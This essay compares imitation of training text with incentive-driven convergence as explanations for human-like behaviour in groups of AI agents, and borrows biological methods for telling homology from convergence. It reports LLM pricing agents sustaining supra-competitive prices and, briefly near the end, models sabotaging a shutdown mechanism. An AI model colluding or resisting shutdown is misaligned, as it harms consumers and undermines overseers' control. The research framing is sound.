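# Telling imitation of human text from incentive-driven behaviour in groups of AI agents

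## Two explanations for human-like behaviour among AI agents

An AI agent, in the current sense, is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. When several agents share a market, a game or an online forum, they often behave much as groups of people do. They form conventions, keep prices high, deceive one another and divide up labour. There are two competing explanations for this. The first is imitation, in which a model behaves a certain way because its training text contained humans, or fictional AIs, behaving that way. The second is incentive-driven convergence, in which different optimisers independently arrive at the same behaviour because the same payoffs favour it. A payoff is what an agent gains or loses in the situation where it acts.

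In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. In each period, both agents set a price, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. The instructions, written in everyday language, made long-run profit the top priority. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

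Agents built on GPT-4 nonetheless kept prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its own price. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The price averaged 1.79 over the last 50 periods, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopolist owning both firms. This elevated price is the trait, or specific measurable behaviour, whose origin is in question.

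Imitation could explain why the agents avoid price wars. Writing about business and economics contains many warnings against price wars, and a model trained on such writing may copy the sensible sellers it describes. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that public documents on antitrust influence the agents directly, but leave open what in the training leads the agents to avoid price wars.

Incentives could produce the same behaviour without any exposure to human text. When two firms compete repeatedly in the same market, a price cut wins customers at first but invites the rival to retaliate, so a seller that looks ahead can earn more by leaving its price alone. Fish and colleagues modelled their market on a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, whose sellers used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates from past profits which price will earn the most over time. Those sellers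 had never processed human text, yet they also came to keep prices above the competitive level.

However, the payoffs do not make high prices inevitable. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games shows which prices sellers can sustain, from near competitive to near monopoly, but does not predict which of them a given pair will reach. In their markets, most text-free agents, which learn only by trial and error, ended near the competitive price. It is therefore possible that the payoffs permit high prices and that something a language model absorbed from text leads it to choose them.

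### From training text to agent

The two causes arise at different stages of an agent's development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a sequence of stages that most developers follow in some form.

It starts with pretraining. A neural network begins with random internal settings, its weights, and developers feed it text, largely from the web, adjusting the weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity that pretraining maximises as

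L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the weights. Nothing in the formula refers to profit or to winning. The sum rises only when the model gives a higher probability to what the text in fact contained next, so this is where imitation enters most directly.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is poorly suited to carrying out requests. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, some written by people and others by larger models. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes from as few as 1,000 examples. The student can pick up a habit this way whether the teacher copied it from people or acquired it through reward.

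During reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and receives a score, and its weights shift towards answers that score well. Sometimes a program sets the score by checking whether code runs or a sum is right. Behaviour that raises such a score becomes more common even if no human text describes it, so incentives can shape the model itself at this stage. In other cases, people compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the scores. The reward then reflects human taste, which makes it harder to distinguish copying people from responding to an incentive.

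The last step is to turn the model into an agent, which van Duijn and colleagues define as a language model plus a harness, the code that assembles each prompt, keeps records and carries out the chosen actions. The prompt assigns a role and states the payoffs. In the pricing experiment, the harness also supplied up to 100 periods of market history and the notes the model had written for itself. Both imitation and incentives can influence behaviour at this stage. The words "profit" and "competitor" may lead the model to imitate a familiar script, and it may use the numbers to calculate which price earns more.

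Outsiders can rarely trace a trait back through these stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that disclosure of training data and development methods is limited and inconsistent. For most leading models, nobody outside the company knows exactly which texts the model was trained on.

### Training reward and payoff

Discussions of incentives in AI often conflate training reward with payoffs. Training reward is the signal that changed a model's weights during reinforcement learning. A payoff is a gain or loss in the current situation, and for a language-model agent it usually exists only as a statement in the prompt.

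In the pricing experiment, profit did not change the model's weights. Fish and colleagues used a service that excluded their queries from later training, so each period's profit reached the agent only as a number in the next prompt. A Q-learning seller, by contrast, uses profit to update the estimates from which it picks its next price. Bichler and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that a prompt, rather than a formal payoff function, specifies a language model's objective.

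A language model acts on a stated payoff only because training gave it a tendency to pursue goals described in words. That tendency could have come from text about people pursuing goals or from reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded success. An agent's response to payoffs therefore does not rule out the influence of text. Incentives may also explain behaviour that no payoff in the prompt favours. A model may bring into the market a habit, such as caution, that earned reward in training on quite different tasks, and changing the payoffs in the prompt does not undo that training.

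### Other sources of the same behaviour

Human-like behaviour may also come from dispositions that developers instil on purpose, for example by writing a set of principles, known as a constitution, and training the model to follow it. Such training may lead agents to cooperate in a game even when they aren't imitating human examples and the game's payoffs don't favour cooperation. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, suggest that alignment training may pull simulated populations towards socially normative answers even when the prompts describe very different characters, though they say this still needs direct testing.

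The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the payoffs. Fish and colleagues ran their market under two sets of instructions. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price typically sells more product. Prices were substantially higher under the first, although agents given that wording also knew, when asked, that lower prices sell more. They also ran auctions in which two bidders valued an item equally, at v, and the winner paid its own bid. Bidders earned 0.115v on average when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, but when reminded that higher bids win more often, they rarely bid low and earned only 0.006v. Both reminders were true, and the payoff rules were the same in both cases.

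Rules built into the simulation can also produce human-like behaviour. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high against each other when they saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and named one price per period. Agents moved towards competition when they saw a summary of past results and gave a set of probabilities over possible prices once every 25 periods. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that a rule may have produced the pattern almost by itself in an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word and whole populations settled on one. According to Barrie and Törnberg, the simulation's code cut each agent's list of words down to the last successful match, which made the agent likely to repeat that word whatever the model had learned.

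Outside the laboratory, people may be steering the agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, studied a forum for AI agents only, which opened in January 2026 and where agents appeared to found a religion and publish manifestos against humanity. The agents' software activated them at regular intervals, so Li took irregular posting as a sign that a person had stepped in. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% looked human-influenced by this measure and 15.3% looked autonomous, with the rest in between. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent, and the platform's own design had prompted one of them. Posting rhythm is an indirect sign, since a faulty server can also make an agent post irregularly, and it did not correlate with promotional or otherwise suspicious content. The percentages are therefore rough estimates, but they are large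 enough that behaviour on such a forum cannot be assumed to come from agents acting on their own.

### Observational equivalence

Even if an experimenter has excluded all of these, the main difficulty remains observational equivalence, which Barrie and Törnberg name in their title. Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations, so collecting more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. Agents that settle on a shared word might be coordinating because they are rewarded for it, or they might be recognising a coordination game from the scientific literature and reproducing the published result.

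The problem extends well beyond published experiments, because human text is largely a record of people responding to incentives. Managers avoid price wars because price wars cost money, and they pass on what they have learned in memoirs, interviews and courses. Fish and colleagues cite work by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills favoured undercutting and earned less. A model that copied the more successful managers would set prices much like a program that had worked out the best policy for itself. Their behaviour would differ only where human habit and the payoffs favour different actions. Biologists meet a similar problem when two species share a feature, which may come from a common ancestor (homology) or may have evolved separately under similar conditions (convergence).

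The agents' written plans do not show which explanation is right either. Fish and colleagues searched 88,419 sentences from these plans and found 239 that mentioned price wars, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with one of these warnings. Prices rose by 0.039, roughly 5% of the monopoly mark-up, while implanting plans to undercut lowered them by about the same amount. This is good evidence that the written concern affects the price, but it does not show where the concern comes from. A model could write "avoid a price war" because managers write it or because it has worked out what a price war would cost.

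*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the team behind the word-matching experiment, accepts that training data may shape results in unintended ways but denies that this makes genuine group dynamics impossible to study. That seems right in principle. The two explanations are equivalent for a particular set of observations, and an experimenter can often find a setting where they predict different things.

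### What depends on the answer

If sellers keep prices high through imitation, a model trained without the relevant text should charge less, and changing the payoffs should make little difference so long as the prompt still resembles a familiar market. The developer could then address the problem by changing the training data, though the fix might not last. Fish and colleagues point out that antitrust cases about AI pricing will add documents to future training sets and could strengthen the tendency. If incentives are responsible, removing text should achieve little, because any competent optimiser would still arrive at high prices. A regulator would do better to change the conditions of the market. A trait that persists after changes to both the training text and the payoffs suggests one of the other sources, such as a trained-in disposition or a rule in the code.

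Some evidence shows that prices change with conditions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that language-model sellers priced 22% above the competitive level when they were alike, but only 10% above it when they differed in patience and 7% when they had unequal access to data. Their theoretical model of self-interested sellers also predicts that such differences weaken collusion, which favours the incentive explanation. Imitation is still possible, because a language model that had learned the economics of cartels from human text might behave the same way.

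The answer also matters to social scientists who use language-model agents as stand-ins for people. Taillandier and colleagues warn that plausible behaviour does not show that the underlying mechanism is right, and that a simulation supported only by its plausibility may fail when conditions differ from those already recorded. Researchers face this risk when they forecast how people would react to a new tax or market rule.

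The two causes can combine. Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students reached the equilibrium of coordination games more often than other people did; those students were presumably both responding to the payoffs and drawing on what they had read. An experiment with four conditions can measure the effects of the two causes, separately and together. To use invented figures, suppose an ordinary model charges 1.79 in a repeated market and 1.60 when the two sellers will meet only once, so that neither can retaliate. A matched model trained without text on pricing charges 1.55 and 1.47 in the same two conditions. Taking 1.47 as the baseline, the text alone adds 0.13, the prospect of retaliation alone adds 0.08, and a further 0.11 appears only when both are present, perhaps because a model trained on text about price wars is quicker to anticipate one. With an interaction that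 large, no single percentage can describe the share due to imitation, so the experimenter has to report the effect of the text separately for each set of payoffs.

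## How biologists tell shared ancestry from convergence

Since the nineteenth century, biologists have worked to distinguish homology, which is similarity inherited from a common ancestor, from convergence, which is similarity that evolved independently. A human arm and a bat's wing are homologous. Both contain the same bones in the same order: one in the upper arm, two in the forearm, a cluster at the wrist, then five digits. Both species inherited this arrangement from a common ancestor, and the bones have since changed to suit grasping in one and flight in the other. Whales resemble fish in their streamlined bodies and fin-like limbs because of convergence, since whales descend from land mammals and acquired this shape after returning to the water.

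In parallel evolution, closely related lineages separately evolve the same feature from a similar starting point, often through changes to the same genes. The threespine stickleback, a small sea fish, colonised many northern lakes after the last ice age, and in many of them its descendants lost most of their bony armour. There is no sharp boundary between parallel evolution and convergence, since all animals are related to some degree. Some biologists distinguish the two by how closely the lineages are related, and others by the genes involved.

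### Darwin's rule and two awkward cases

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin warned that adaptive features, however important to the animal, are "almost valueless to the systematist", the naturalist who classifies species. Animals from very different lines can adapt to similar conditions and come to look alike, which hides how they are related. His example was the whale and the fish. He kept the claim in every edition up to 1872, as the side-by-side texts at Darwin Online show.

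Darwin argued for common ancestry from the bones shared by the human hand, the bat's wing, the porpoise's fin and the horse's leg, even though those bones are useful to their owners. He stressed that the same framework serves very different purposes. Lewens explains in *Backwards in Retrospect* that this matters because natural selection can only pick among the variants that exist, and ancestry limits what those are. Four limbs built on one plan for four different jobs would therefore point to a common ancestor even if the fittest available variant had always spread.

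Similarities that serve the same purpose can also be evidence of common ancestry. The genetic code, by which cells translate three-letter stretches of DNA into the building blocks of proteins, does the same job in every organism. Francis Crick argued in 1968 that its universality was strong evidence for common ancestry. Biologists have since found a few slightly different codes but have kept his conclusion. Sober and Steel (2018), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, use probability theory to work out which useful similarities are good evidence.

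### The likelihood ratio

Sober, a philosopher, and Steel, a mathematician, start from the law of likelihood. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Suppose that species A and B share a trait, X. Under common ancestry (CA) they descend from one ancestral species, and under separate ancestry (SA) their lines go back to different origins. Writing Pr(O | H) for the probability of an observation O if hypothesis H is true, the likelihood ratio is

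LR = Pr(A and B have X | CA) / Pr(A and B have X | SA)

A ratio above 1 favours common ancestry, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the similarity is no evidence either way.

Let p be the probability that a species has X, the same for both species and under both hypotheses. If the ancestors were separate, A's state has no bearing on B's, so the denominator is p × p. If there was a common ancestor, the numerator is p (the probability that B has X) multiplied by the probability that A has X given that B does. One p cancels, which leaves

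LR = Pr(A has X | B has X, CA) / p

When the two species split very recently, A almost certainly matches B, and the ratio is close to 1/p. The ratio is about 2 for a trait that half of all species would have anyway, and about 100 for a trait that one in a hundred would have.

For older splits the calculation needs a model of how traits change. Sober and Steel use the equal-input model, which can be pictured as a series of random events that reset a lineage's state. Each reset produces X with probability p, whatever the state was before. Let r be the rate of resets and t the time since the common ancestor. The path from A back to the ancestor and forward again to B has length 2t, so the probability of no reset anywhere along it is e^(−2rt), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Without a reset, A must match B. With at least one, A has X with probability p. Therefore

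Pr(A has X | B has X, CA) = e^(−2rt) + (1 − e^(−2rt))p

and dividing by p gives

LR = 1 + ((1 − p)/p) e^(−2rt)

Suppose e^(−2rt) = 0.5, meaning there is an even chance that neither line has had a reset since the split. For a trait with p = 0.5, the ratio is 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is very weak evidence. For a trait with p = 0.01, it is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 1/p shortcut gives 2 and 100, so it overstates the evidence but puts the two traits in the right order. With more time, the ratio falls towards 1. If e^(−2rt) is only 0.01, the ratio for the rare trait is 1.99.

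A ratio of 50.5 means that the similarity is 50.5 times as probable under common ancestry as under the alternative. How probable common ancestry is relative to the alternative also depends on how plausible each was beforehand. When several traits evolve independently, their ratios multiply, so ten shared traits with a ratio of 1.5 each give a combined ratio of about 58. The same calculation must include differences. Sober (2024) points out in *Common Ancestry* that if matches favour common ancestry, mismatches must count against it, so a researcher who lists only the similarities will overstate the case.

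The basic result, that a shared trait favours common ancestry at all, does not require the equal-input model. Sober and Steel derive it from five assumptions:

- The probability that a species has the trait is the same under both hypotheses.
- Given the ancestor's state, the state of one descendant has no further bearing on the other's.
- No probability is exactly 0 or 1.
- Separate ancestors have independent states.
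- A change in the ancestor's state shifts the probability of the trait in the same direction in both descendants.

The last assumption can fail. Sober and Steel imagine an ancestor with three possible states, whose probabilities are 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Selection drives species A to the middle state only from the first state, and species B only from the third. If both species are now in the middle state, a common ancestor was almost certainly in that state too, so the probability of this match under common ancestry is about 0.02. With separate ancestors, A's could have been in the first or middle state and B's in the middle or third, so the probability is about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26. The match is therefore evidence for separate ancestry, which makes it about 13 times as probable.

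### How selection changes the value of a similarity

Directional selection pushes a population towards a trait or away from it, so the trait's probability changes over time. Let q be the probability that the ancestor had X, s the probability that X would eventually settle at, and θ = e^(−rt) the chance that a single line has had no reset. Sober and Steel's ratio becomes

LR = {q[s + (1 − s)θ]² + (1 − q)[s(1 − θ)]²} / [qθ + s(1 − θ)]²

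The numerator adds the probabilities of the two ways both descendants could have X, from an ancestor with it or from one without it. The denominator is the square of the probability that a single species has X. Selection for the trait makes s larger than q, and selection against it makes s smaller. Under drift, where chance alone changes the trait, s and q are equal.

For example, take q = 0.1 and again let e^(−2rt) be 0.5. Under drift the ratio is 5.5. If selection favours the trait, with s = 0.9, the ratio drops to 1.4. If selection opposes it, with s = 0.01, the ratio rises to 9.3. Sober and Steel prove that this order holds generally in their model, so shared deleterious traits are better evidence of common ancestry than neutral ones, and neutral ones are better than adaptive ones. This is because a beneficial trait would probably have turned up in separate lines anyway, while a harmful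 one is unlikely to have spread twice, which makes inheritance the more likely explanation.

Stabilising selection makes adaptive traits better evidence of common ancestry than neutral ones. It removes departures from a population's existing state, which lowers the rate of change, r, without necessarily altering p. In the earlier example, a rare trait gave a ratio of only 1.99 after a long time. Halving r raises e^(−2rt) from 0.01 to 0.1 and the ratio to 10.9. Useful traits of this kind therefore preserve evidence of ancestry that drift would have erased. Sober and Steel suggest that this is why limb bones and the genetic code are such good evidence. A mutation that altered the code would change many proteins at once, and few organisms could survive it.

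Darwin's rule therefore works for traits that selection newly produced, such as the whale's outline, but not for useful traits that selection has only maintained. Sober and Steel caution that their ranking comes from one simple model. The comparison still has to be worked out for other models, such as those in which small changes are more likely than large ones.

In *Modus Darwin Reconsidered*, Helgeson (2018) raises the more basic objection that such ratios depend on choices nobody can justify. In Helgeson's example, a bone measures 1 cm in one species and 4 cm in another. If its possible lengths run from 1 to 10 cm, the ratio is almost exactly 1. With a range of 1 to 5 cm, the same bones favour separate ancestry, and with a range of 1 to 15 cm, they favour common ancestry. Nothing in evolutionary theory fixes the range. The ratio also depends on how long the species have been evolving,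 and nineteenth-century estimates of the age of geological eras differed more than a hundredfold.

Helgeson also reads Darwin's warning differently, as advice on choosing between family trees that all assume common ancestry. That comparison is more robust, because in a worked example with three species, the ranking of the possible trees stayed the same however much Helgeson lengthened the time scale, provided that every branch lengthened in proportion. The objection most weakens the evidence from near matches on measurements like bone length. Exact matches on a two-state trait still favour common ancestry under the five assumptions, but how strongly depends on p, so a biologist who calls a shared trait strong evidence needs independent grounds for thinking that it would otherwise be rare.

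### Structure, position and the family tree

Biologists usually start with anatomy. Rohde, writing on the simple excretory organs of flatworms and similar animals, lists criteria that Rieger and Tyler drew up in 1985. Homologous structures have similar positions relative to their neighbours and similar arrangements of parts. Structures that look quite different may still be homologous if a series of intermediate forms connects them. The more closely a similarity follows particular environmental conditions, the more likely it is to be convergent. By these criteria, the whale's flipper is homologous with the arm and the wing. It contains the bones of a mammal's forelimb in the usual order, and that limb resembles a fin only in animals that swim.

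In 1982 Colin Patterson, a palaeontologist at the Natural History Museum in London, set out three tests that a proposed homology has to pass: similarity, conjunction and congruence.

Similarity covers structure, position and development, much like Rieger and Tyler's list. Conjunction means that the two structures must not occur together in one animal. If an animal had both arms and feathered wings, they could not be two versions of the same organ. The vertebrae in a single backbone fail this test because they are repeated parts of one body rather than one part inherited by two species. Congruence means that the trait must fit the family tree that other traits support. Parallel evolution typically passes the similarity test but fails the congruence test, while convergence tends to fail both.

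Patterson regarded congruence as the decisive test. For example, whales share mammary glands and three small middle-ear bones with land mammals. Grouping whales with fish because of their shape would require all of these features to have evolved twice, whereas grouping them with land mammals requires only the shape to have evolved twice.

Critics call this method circular, since biologists infer the tree from traits and then use the tree to judge whether those traits come from shared ancestry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021) describes one reply, which separates "primary" homology, an initial judgement that two structures look alike in the relevant ways, from "secondary" homology, a conclusion about ancestry drawn only after analysing many traits. Biologists can also reduce the circularity by leaving out the disputed trait and building the tree from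 DNA. The problem is serious when a researcher has no data other than the traits under study.

An evolutionary tree also shows the order in which traits evolved, which can rule out an adaptive explanation. The skull of a newborn mammal has sutures, flexible joints that let it squeeze through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles have them too, though they only have to climb out of a broken egg. Sober concludes in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, that the sutures were already present in the mammals' ancestors before live birth evolved. If so, they did not originally evolve to help with birth. Lewens doubts that Darwin, who first discussed the case, had ancestry in mind, because Darwin attributed the sutures to "laws of growth", but the inference is a good one either way.

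*Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* (Huey, Garland and Turelli, 2019) describes a similar case, the marine iguana of the Galápagos. Early researchers took several features of its physiology for adaptations to diving before anyone had measured the same features in its relatives on land. When physiologists did so, many of the features turned out to be common to the whole family of lizards.

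### Shared gardens, islands and flasks

Anatomy and evolutionary trees cannot always show whether a similarity is inherited. Plants may be short because they carry genes for shortness or because they grew in poor soil, and animals may behave alike because each has learned from similar surroundings. In *Finding a Mate With No Social Skills*, Marriott and Chebib (2015) list individual learning alongside common descent, convergence and mimicry as ways animals can come to behave alike without social contact.

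A common-garden experiment separates inheritance from the direct effects of the surroundings by raising organisms from different places under the same conditions. In the 1930s and 1940s, Jens Clausen, David Keck and William Hiesey grew yarrow, a wild flower, from sites across California in shared gardens at several altitudes. Plants from the high mountains stayed short even near sea level, so at least part of the difference was inherited. Differences that disappear in a common garden come from the surroundings. Researchers may need to raise more than one generation, because a mother's condition can affect her offspring through the seed or egg. They also still need an evolutionary tree to tell homology from convergence, because species that share an inherited trait may have got it from one common ancestor or from separate ancestors.

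Separate islands can serve as natural replicates. *Anolis* lizards live on the four large Caribbean islands, Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Each island has long-legged species that run on the lower trunks of trees, slender, short-legged species that creep along twigs, and other types that live higher up. If each type had evolved once and then spread, the twig lizards of Cuba and Jamaica would be close relatives. In 1998 Jonathan Losos and colleagues compared the lizards' DNA and found that species from different islands were generally not close relatives even when they looked alike, so the same set of body types had evolved several times.

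This is strong evidence that the habitat favours those bodies. But all the islands' lizards belong to one group and develop in similar ways, so the result does not show what a very different kind of animal would have become in the same trees. Losos and colleagues also tested whether the surroundings directly affect how a lizard's body grows. In an experiment published in 2000, they raised young brown anoles on either broad or narrow surfaces, and those on broad surfaces grew slightly longer hind legs. The effect was much smaller than the differences between species, so it could have contributed to the pattern but could not explain all of it.

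In experimental evolution, researchers control both the ancestor and the conditions. Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain in 1988, and his laboratory kept them on the same limited supply of glucose. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells. The flasks also contained citrate, which this bacterium normally cannot consume when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved the ability to use it, after about 31,000 generations. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then restarted that population from frozen samples, and citrate use evolved again only in restarts from generation 20,000 or later. The bacteria needed a particular history before they could use citrate, even though it had been available to all twelve populations throughout.

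The twelve populations shared a founder, so they may have evolved the same traits because they began with the same genes. Michael Travisano and colleagues addressed this in 1995 by starting from lines that had already diverged. They took one strain from each of the twelve populations, founded three new populations from each strain, and grew all 36 on a different sugar, maltose. At first, the strains differed considerably in how well they grew on maltose. After 1,000 generations, the populations had largely converged in how well they grew, but their cell size, which mattered less for growth, still reflected their separate histories.

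### Why related species are not separate observations

Biologists often compare many species to see whether a trait is associated with a certain environment or with another trait. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, showed that the usual statistics are invalid for such comparisons because they treat every species as an independent observation. Suppose a biologist measures brain and body size in eight species that form four pairs of close relatives. Members of a pair are alike mainly because they have had little time to diverge. A standard test would count eight independent observations, though there are really not many more than four.

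In Felsenstein's worst case, 40 species belong to two groups of 20 close relatives. Within each group, two traits are unrelated, but the groups differ in their averages for both traits, and a straight line can always be drawn through two averages. An ordinary regression on simulated data of this kind showed a statistically significant relationship, even though the data contained closer to three independent points than to 40. Sampling species at random does not help, because the sampled species still come from the same two groups.

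Felsenstein's solution was to analyse differences between relatives. If species 1 and 2 are closest relatives, the difference in body size between them, X₁ − X₂, reflects only what has happened since they split, and is independent of the difference between species 3 and 4. He treated evolution as Brownian motion, a random walk in which the expected spread grows with time, and scaled each difference, or contrast, as

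(X₁ − X₂) / √(s²(v₁ + v₂))

where v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the two branches since the split and s² is the rate at which the trait's variance builds up. The next step is to replace each pair by an estimate of its ancestor and compare the ancestors in the same way. Eight species yield seven independent contrasts for body size and seven for brain size, and the biologist can then test whether the two sets go together.

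The method requires a detailed tree with branch lengths, and researchers must accept Brownian motion as a model of evolution. If the tree is uncertain, they can limit comparisons to pairs of species that are clearly separate from one another on the tree, such as two seals, two bats and two deer, but this discards at least half the data. Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that respond almost immediately to current conditions. Ancestry leaves no trace in such traits, so each species can count separately. He doubted that this happens often and asked researchers who rely on this assumption to state it.

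Comparisons of just two species are weaker still. Huey and colleagues describe a physiologist who compares a muskrat with a guinea pig and attributes the differences in their hearts and circulation to diving. The differences could also come from the guinea pig's domestication, its high-altitude origins, or the tens of millions of years the two animals have evolved separately.

Anthropologists met the same difficulty, which they call Galton's problem, a century before Felsenstein's paper. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a survey of customs among some 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute in London. In 65 of them, husbands lived permanently with their wives' families. Tylor calculated that about nine of those 65 would also have rules requiring a husband and his wife's relatives to avoid each other if the two customs were unrelated. He found 14, and argued that one custom had led to the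 other. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the peoples were independent. Some might have inherited both customs from a common source or copied them from neighbours, in which case Tylor had counted one event several times.

Ruth Mace and Mark Pagel proposed in 1994 that anthropologists use family trees of languages to count how many times a custom changed independently, much as biologists use trees of species. The method handles customs inherited from a common source better than borrowed ones. Neighbouring peoples may speak unrelated languages and still adopt each other's customs, so a language tree can make a single invention look like several.

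### Deep homology

Homology and convergence are harder to tell apart when organs that evolved separately develop under the control of the same inherited genes. Neil Shubin, Cliff Tabin and Sean Carroll named this deep homology in 1997. A mouse's eye has a single lens, and a fly's eye consists of hundreds of small units. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had at most simple light-sensitive organs, so the two kinds of complex eye evolved separately. Yet both depend on versions of one gene, known as Pax6 in mice and *eyeless* in flies. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the fly's gene in parts of the body where it is normally inactive, and eyes grew on legs, wings and antennae. The mouse's version also produced eyes when they put it into flies, and these were fly eyes.

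The gene is therefore homologous in the two animals, although the eyes, as complex organs, are not. Bird and bat wings are likewise homologous as forelimbs, because both animals inherited the limb from a common ancestor, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor could not fly. Whether two wings are "the same" depends on the level at which they are compared.

Stickleback armour shows that the question applies to genes as well as to visible traits. Most lake populations that lost their bony plates did so separately, but through the same old variant of a gene called *Eda*. They inherited this variant from shared ancestors, and sea-dwelling sticklebacks still carry it at low frequency. Some lake populations have also lost their pelvic spines, often through separate mutations, with different lakes carrying different deletions near a gene called *Pitx1*.

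Two lineages can use the same gene to build similar organs even if their common ancestor did not use it that way. Pax6 helps to form parts of the brain, nose and pancreas as well as the eye, and such versatile genes often gain new functions as species evolve. Two lineages could each have recruited Pax6 for their eyes separately, and the fewer suitable genes there were, the less surprising that coincidence would be. Biologists have more reason to infer a common origin when a whole set of genes acts in the same sequence in both organs, because two lineages are far less likely to have recruited the entire set separately.

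## Writing the two explanations as predictions that can fail

Whether AI agents and people "do the same thing" depends on how one defines the behaviour. In an invented example, six copies of one language model work together on 50 programming tasks, and one of them soon starts assigning work to the other five. An observer might conclude that the agents invented a norm of having a manager. Nobody could test that conclusion as it stands, because it does not specify what counts as having a manager, which agents it covers or what result would prove it wrong.

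### From a loose claim to a trait

A testable trait would be that a single agent issues at least 80% of the assignments over the last ten tasks and the others carry them out. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, recommend also stating what a definition excludes. This definition should exclude groups in which the prompt or harness appointed a coordinator, and groups in which one agent calls itself the manager while the rest ignore it. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, likewise insist on measuring actions, because a language-model agent may apologise and promise to change without doing anything differently.

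The experimenter should fix the cut-off before seeing any results. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same model answers with different automated judges and different rules for borderline scores, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Anagnou and Salge propose a definition of "norm" that assumes nothing about the agents' inner workings. A trait must meet three conditions to count as a norm. First, variation in the trait must decrease across the population. Second, the agents must maintain the trait by rewarding or punishing one another, so that it normally disappears if the experimenter removes their means of doing so. Agents that each work out the same best reply on their own do not meet this condition, though they are a clear case of incentive-driven convergence. Third, repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to settle on different versions of the trait.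 High-speed trading does not meet this third condition, because competition drives every such market towards the fastest speed that technology allows.

The definition should also specify the population. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge discuss, a model often gave up a correct answer after its prompt listed the same wrong answer from several other participants. Those participants were lines of text that could not respond, so the result describes one model's conformity, not a norm in a group. Population size can matter too, so a result for six agents may not hold for sixty. Flint and colleagues found that the word a population settles on becomes predictable above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the available words.

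Even a group that meets the whole definition of a norm may have got its norm from either human text or incentives. The Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues appear to have had a norm in this sense, although they had no human text. They punished undercutting with temporary price wars and settled on different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

Each hypothesis therefore has to name a cause. Under imitation, one agent takes charge because the training text is full of teams with managers. Under incentive-driven convergence, one agent takes charge because duplicated work loses points and central assignment prevents duplication. The experimenter should add any simpler explanation that the set-up allows, such as the harness always letting the same agent speak first. A simpler explanation mattered in a case described by Gupta and colleagues, in which some models sabotaged a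 mechanism for shutting them down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that much of this behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

Asking agents for their reasons can change the behaviour being studied. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each agent received 10 points a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Each contributed point therefore earned the group 1.6 points but returned only 0.4 to the contributor. Because high contributions could reflect shared expectations, strategy or imitation, the researchers privately asked each agent what was typical and what was acceptable, and included the answers in later prompts. This step alone raised average contributions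 by 0.58 to 1.39 points, depending on the model. The researchers could measure this effect only because they also ran groups without the questions.

The incentive explanation also requires agents to respond to payoffs. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that cooperation and norms exist only among parties with something at stake, and that language-model agents have nothing at stake. For Anagnou and Salge, an agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat. This behavioural criterion is more useful to an experimenter, who can check it in a pilot. If agents ignore points even when choosing between two buttons worth 1 and 10, changing the payoffs in a harder task will reveal little.

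### Choosing a trait that separates the explanations

The likelihood ratio that biologists use to test for shared ancestry also shows which traits are worth testing in agents. Here p is the probability that an agent would show a trait under the given payoffs without having learned it from people. If almost any payoff maximiser would show the trait, p is close to 1 and the trait is little evidence of copying.

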